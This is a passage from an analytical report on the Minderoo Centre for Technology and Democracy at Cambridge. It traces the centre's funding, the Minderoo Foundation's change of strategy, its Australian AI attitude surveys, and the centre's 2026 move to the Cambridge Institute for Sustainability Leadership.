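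These subjects do not include technical safety. Researchers in that field study, for example, whether developers can make an advanced model reliably follow their intentions, detect when it is deceiving them, or stop it from helping someone build a weapon. In its main reports, the centre came closest to this work in the part of the facial recognition scorecard on accuracy and bias, which sets out what evidence an assessor should look for but does not offer a new way to make software safer.

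The foundation never asked for technical research, and a small team drawn largely from the social sciences and humanities would have been an odd choice for it. The centre's work has some practical overlap with efforts to control advanced AI, because a regulator that can stop a police force from using a faulty system needs many of the same things as one that oversees an AI developer, such as independent tests and access to records. But a donor whose main worry is losing control of advanced AI should not count the Minderoo gift as money spent on that problem.

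## What happened when the first funding ended

In November 2023, a little over three years after the foundation's first grants to universities, Cambridge reorganised much of its research on technology and society by launching the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute brought together the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy stayed at CRASSH, its first host, until July 2026, when it moved to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL) with a new gift from the foundation.

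### The institute that the centre did not join

The Institute for Technology and Humanity is a shared structure whose three centres keep their own names. It describes this arrangement as "co-locating" them to encourage collaboration. The philosopher Stephen Cave became director of the institute, while Anna Korhonen ran the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the historian Matthew Connelly ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. If the Minderoo centre had joined, it could presumably have kept its name, director and donor.

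According to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, Connelly's colleagues study disasters that could end civilisation, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and super-volcanoes, as well as dangers from AI. Korhonen's centre builds AI, including software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. Researchers at the Leverhulme centre work on the ethics and design of AI, including discrimination and how products affect users' wellbeing. Their work is the closest of the three to the Minderoo centre's, but the Minderoo researchers pay more attention to who owns a technology and who can hold the owners to account.

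Money may have been another difference. *Google to fund new AI research centre at University of Cambridge* (Hassan, 2023) reported that Google had become the first funding partner of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI a month before the launch. Scientists from the company and the university were to work together under a long-term agreement. Given the foundation's worry about industry capture, it would have been awkward for the Minderoo Centre to share an institute with a Google-funded laboratory, though universities often accept such arrangements. The university did not explain in its announcement why it left the Minderoo Centre out. The reason may simply be that the centre already had a host and a donor.

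### The end of Frontier Technology

John Hartman, the Minderoo Foundation's former chief investment officer, became its chief executive in October 2022 and wanted it to work on fewer issues and prioritize Australia, according to Wikipedia's *Minderoo Foundation*. In April 2024, staff learned that about 100 of them, a third of the workforce, would lose their jobs or move to other roles (Thompson, 2024, *Forrests' $10b philanthropic foundation to cut 100 jobs*). The foundation also consolidated several of its international offices.

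The Minderoo Foundation's new strategy for the years to 2030 reduced more than ten initiatives to three, on oceans, vulnerable communities and gender equality, according to The Nightly's *Barrister and businessman Allan Myers to replace Forrests as chair of Minderoo*. Frontier Technology, the programme that had paid for the Cambridge centre, was not among the three, and the foundation's home page does not list it as a focus area in late 2026.

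The foundation had stopped treating large technology companies as one of its main subjects. It was not short of money. Minderoo Foundation's *Financial Report 2024/2025* (2025) puts its net assets at A$8.1 billion in June 2024, more than four times the 2020 figure.

The foundation kept AI within a category called Impact Missions. *2024 was a transformative year for Minderoo Foundation* (Hartman, 2024) described these as a way to respond quickly to "urgent crises". Emma McDonald, the foundation executive on the centre's advisory board in March 2024, was acting head of Impact Missions, so responsibility for Cambridge had probably already moved to that category. A flexible crisis budget is a less secure source of money for a research centre than a programme devoted to its subject, because the foundation can always decide that a war or a flood is more urgent.

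### What became of the other universities

Cambridge appears to be the only one of the five original members of the Tech Impact Network that still has the foundation's support.

The clearest break was in Perth, where the University of Western Australia lab that had coordinated the network dropped the Minderoo name. Its successor, the UWA Tech & Policy Lab, says that the foundation's gifts came in 2020 and 2021 and that the lab's researchers have "no ongoing affiliation" with the foundation. The lab has a team of 20 and is now funded by government, the university and industry. The university made it a strategic research centre in November 2023. Julia Powles, who designed the network, left the lab to run a technology law institute in Los Angeles, according to UCLA School of Law's *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025).

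At Oxford, the challenge fund paid for separate projects that ended. One ran from October 2022 to January 2024 and held five public events about AI at a library in south London. The University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance* says the project aimed to reach people who are often excluded from discussions of AI. In Los Angeles, Safiya Noble and Sarah T. Roberts still lead research centres on the internet and digital justice, and the Perth lab lists both as collaborators. Meredith Whittaker left her Minderoo professorship at New York University and became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022.

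People and ideas from the network have outlasted the funding. The Perth lab lost Minderoo as a donor but still describes its purpose as "tackling lawlessness" in technology, the first of the foundation's three aims in 2020. Cambridge kept Minderoo's funding and now has a host that talks about technology quite differently, as the 2026 announcement shows.

### The foundation's new interest in AI

By 2025 the foundation was working on AI again, mainly in Australia. It commissioned national research on public attitudes to AI, which its *Impact Report 2025* (2025) presents as a way to shape policy. Late that year it set up SafeAI, a group of experts, campaigners and officials who discuss how Australia can benefit from AI with safeguards in place.

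Its researchers repeated the survey, and Minderoo Foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* reported the July 2026 results. Of more than 2,000 Australians, 46% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits and 33% thought the opposite. Some 63% said AI was moving too fast. Asked to choose between minimal, balanced and strict rules, 53% chose balanced. That was down eight points since August 2025, with most of the shift towards strict rules.

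The word "balanced" makes the middle option sound appealing. The foundation's own researchers had noticed this problem, writing in Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report August 2025* (2025) that most focus group participants favoured balance but had little idea what it would mean in practice. When interviewers offered only minimal or strict rules, 69% chose strict ones, even if they limited innovation somewhat. That question is cruder but more informative, since people have to choose whether they would rather regulate too little or too much.

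The August 2025 research also identified "clear opportunities for Minderoo" to argue for government protection, and identified children as the most promising subject. This is research for a campaign, which differs from the work a university centre is supposed to do, though that does not make the percentages wrong.

Australia's deputy prime minister and two other ministers attended a meeting that SafeAI held at Parliament House in Canberra on 14 May 2026, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026). Andrew Forrest spoke about safe development at an AI conference in Shanghai. The foundation and Tsinghua University also brought together officials, scientists and industry leaders from the United States and China to discuss the shared risks of the most advanced AI.

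In 2022 the Minderoo Foundation wanted to "dismantle the power imbalance" between large technology companies and society. In *8 things to know about artificial intelligence*, the foundation instead says that Australia should not have to choose between innovation and safety. It still wants creators to get a fair deal when companies train AI on their work. But the foundation had become more conciliatory towards industry before the centre moved to CISL, so CISL cannot be the only reason for the change in tone.

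### Was there a gap in the money?

Whether the first gift ran out before the second arrived depends on when its five years began. They ended in August 2025, eleven months before the new gift, if they began in August 2020, but were not quite over when it arrived if they began with the centre's formal launch in September 2021.

The centre clearly had some money in between. It was still publishing in November 2025, when it released a survey of novelists supported by a public grant. It also had savings from earlier years, though it may have spent some of them well before the first gift ended, since its core team grew from eight to ten in 2023-24. The foundation may also have extended the first gift without announcing it. It seems most likely that the centre relied on savings and outside grants, in which case it would not have needed a rescue.

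Even so, staff may have been anxious. A donor that has closed the relevant programme and cut a third of its workforce is hard to rely on, and researchers on fixed-term contracts usually start looking for other jobs well before the money stops.

### The 2026 gift and the move to CISL

On 20 July 2026 the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (2026) announced that the centre had joined it and that the foundation would give £3 million over three years. Gina Neff remained the centre's executive director. The institute works with business leaders, policymakers and practitioners around the world, and tries to make the economy more sustainable by changing markets.

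The new gift averages £1 million a year, up from the £800,000 the foundation paid in 2022-23. Inflation has probably taken up more than half of the increase. Since July 2025 the foundation has also promised that new grants to not-for-profit organisations will cover administration and other indirect costs. If it applied that rule to Cambridge, some of the £1 million will pay for overheads that did not appear in the centre's earlier accounts, and little extra may be left for research.

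The commitment is also shorter, at three years instead of five, and smaller relative to the foundation's spending. £1 million is about A$2 million, or roughly 0.5% of the budget of more than A$400 million that the foundation's board approved for 2025-26. In 2020-21, a payment of £800,000 would have been about 1% of the foundation's spending. The smaller share could make the foundation less inclined to interfere, but also quicker to let the gift lapse.

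CISL gave separate purposes for the gift and the partnership. The gift is to continue the centre's interdisciplinary research to inform policy, strengthen democratic institutions and improve the governance of AI and digital technology. Those aims also fit the centre's founding mission. The partnership is to "help businesses navigate the AI transition" and encourage better approaches to AI. As described, the foundation's money is for democracy and governance, and the work with businesses comes from the new host, though staff time is harder to divide in this way.

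Neff said CISL offered "another avenue for us to translate research into impact". Lindsay Hooper, CISL's chief executive, praised the centre's record and wanted to see what its researchers could do with her institute's business networks. CISL also gains expertise in AI governance when the companies it works with want guidance on AI. The foundation described its support as part of its work on international cooperation and said the partnership would "equip leaders to respond to shared challenges".

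### From challenging companies to advising them

When Neff became director in 2021, she wanted to put democratic values above corporate interests. The centre's entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities calls for "democratic control over tech monopolies". In its 2023-24 annual report, the centre still said its founders had wanted "to shift the balance of power around digital technologies". In the July 2026 announcement, CISL did not mention monopolies or corporate power, and it described businesses mainly as organisations that need trusted advice.

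The centre may have found a way to gain wider influence. Most companies buy AI rather than develop it, and their interests often conflict with the developers'. A bank that refuses to buy recruitment software until the seller shows independent tests for bias may change the product sooner than Parliament would. The centre had already spent years supplying evidence to lawmakers, with results that are hard to trace, so trying another audience makes sense. Its research on data centres and undersea cables should also fit well in a sustainability institute, perhaps better than at CRASSH.

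The centre had already been in contact with companies. In 2022-23 it listed the dating app Bumble and Amazon's cloud computing business among the organisations it had worked or talked with on the Online Safety Bill.

The centre may now have a reason to go easier on companies. CISL depends on good relations with business, so a researcher there might hesitate to publish a report that embarrasses a member of its network, even if nobody forbade it. Needing access to businesses could affect research in much the same way as needing their money. The risk would be much greater if large AI developers were among CISL's paying partners than if the partners were mostly manufacturers and retailers.

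Both readings could be right about different projects. The wording is fairly weak evidence because it comes from the new host, which naturally described the centre in terms its business audience would like. The centre's own description still includes its warning about the uncontrolled power of technology companies.

The centre's choice of projects will be better evidence of its independence. In 2023-24 it helped the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, draft a bill to protect workers from harmful uses of AI. Neff co-chaired the advisory committee, and her staff ran its secretariat. Many employers would dislike such a law, so a similar project at CISL would suggest that the centre had kept its independence. Producing only guides to responsible AI adoption would suggest that it had not.

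The move happened less than five months ago, so most research begun at CISL will not have been published yet. CISL promised to announce initiatives on "transitions to sustainable AI economies" soon. It has not said whether these will deal with the companies that develop AI or only with the businesses that use it.
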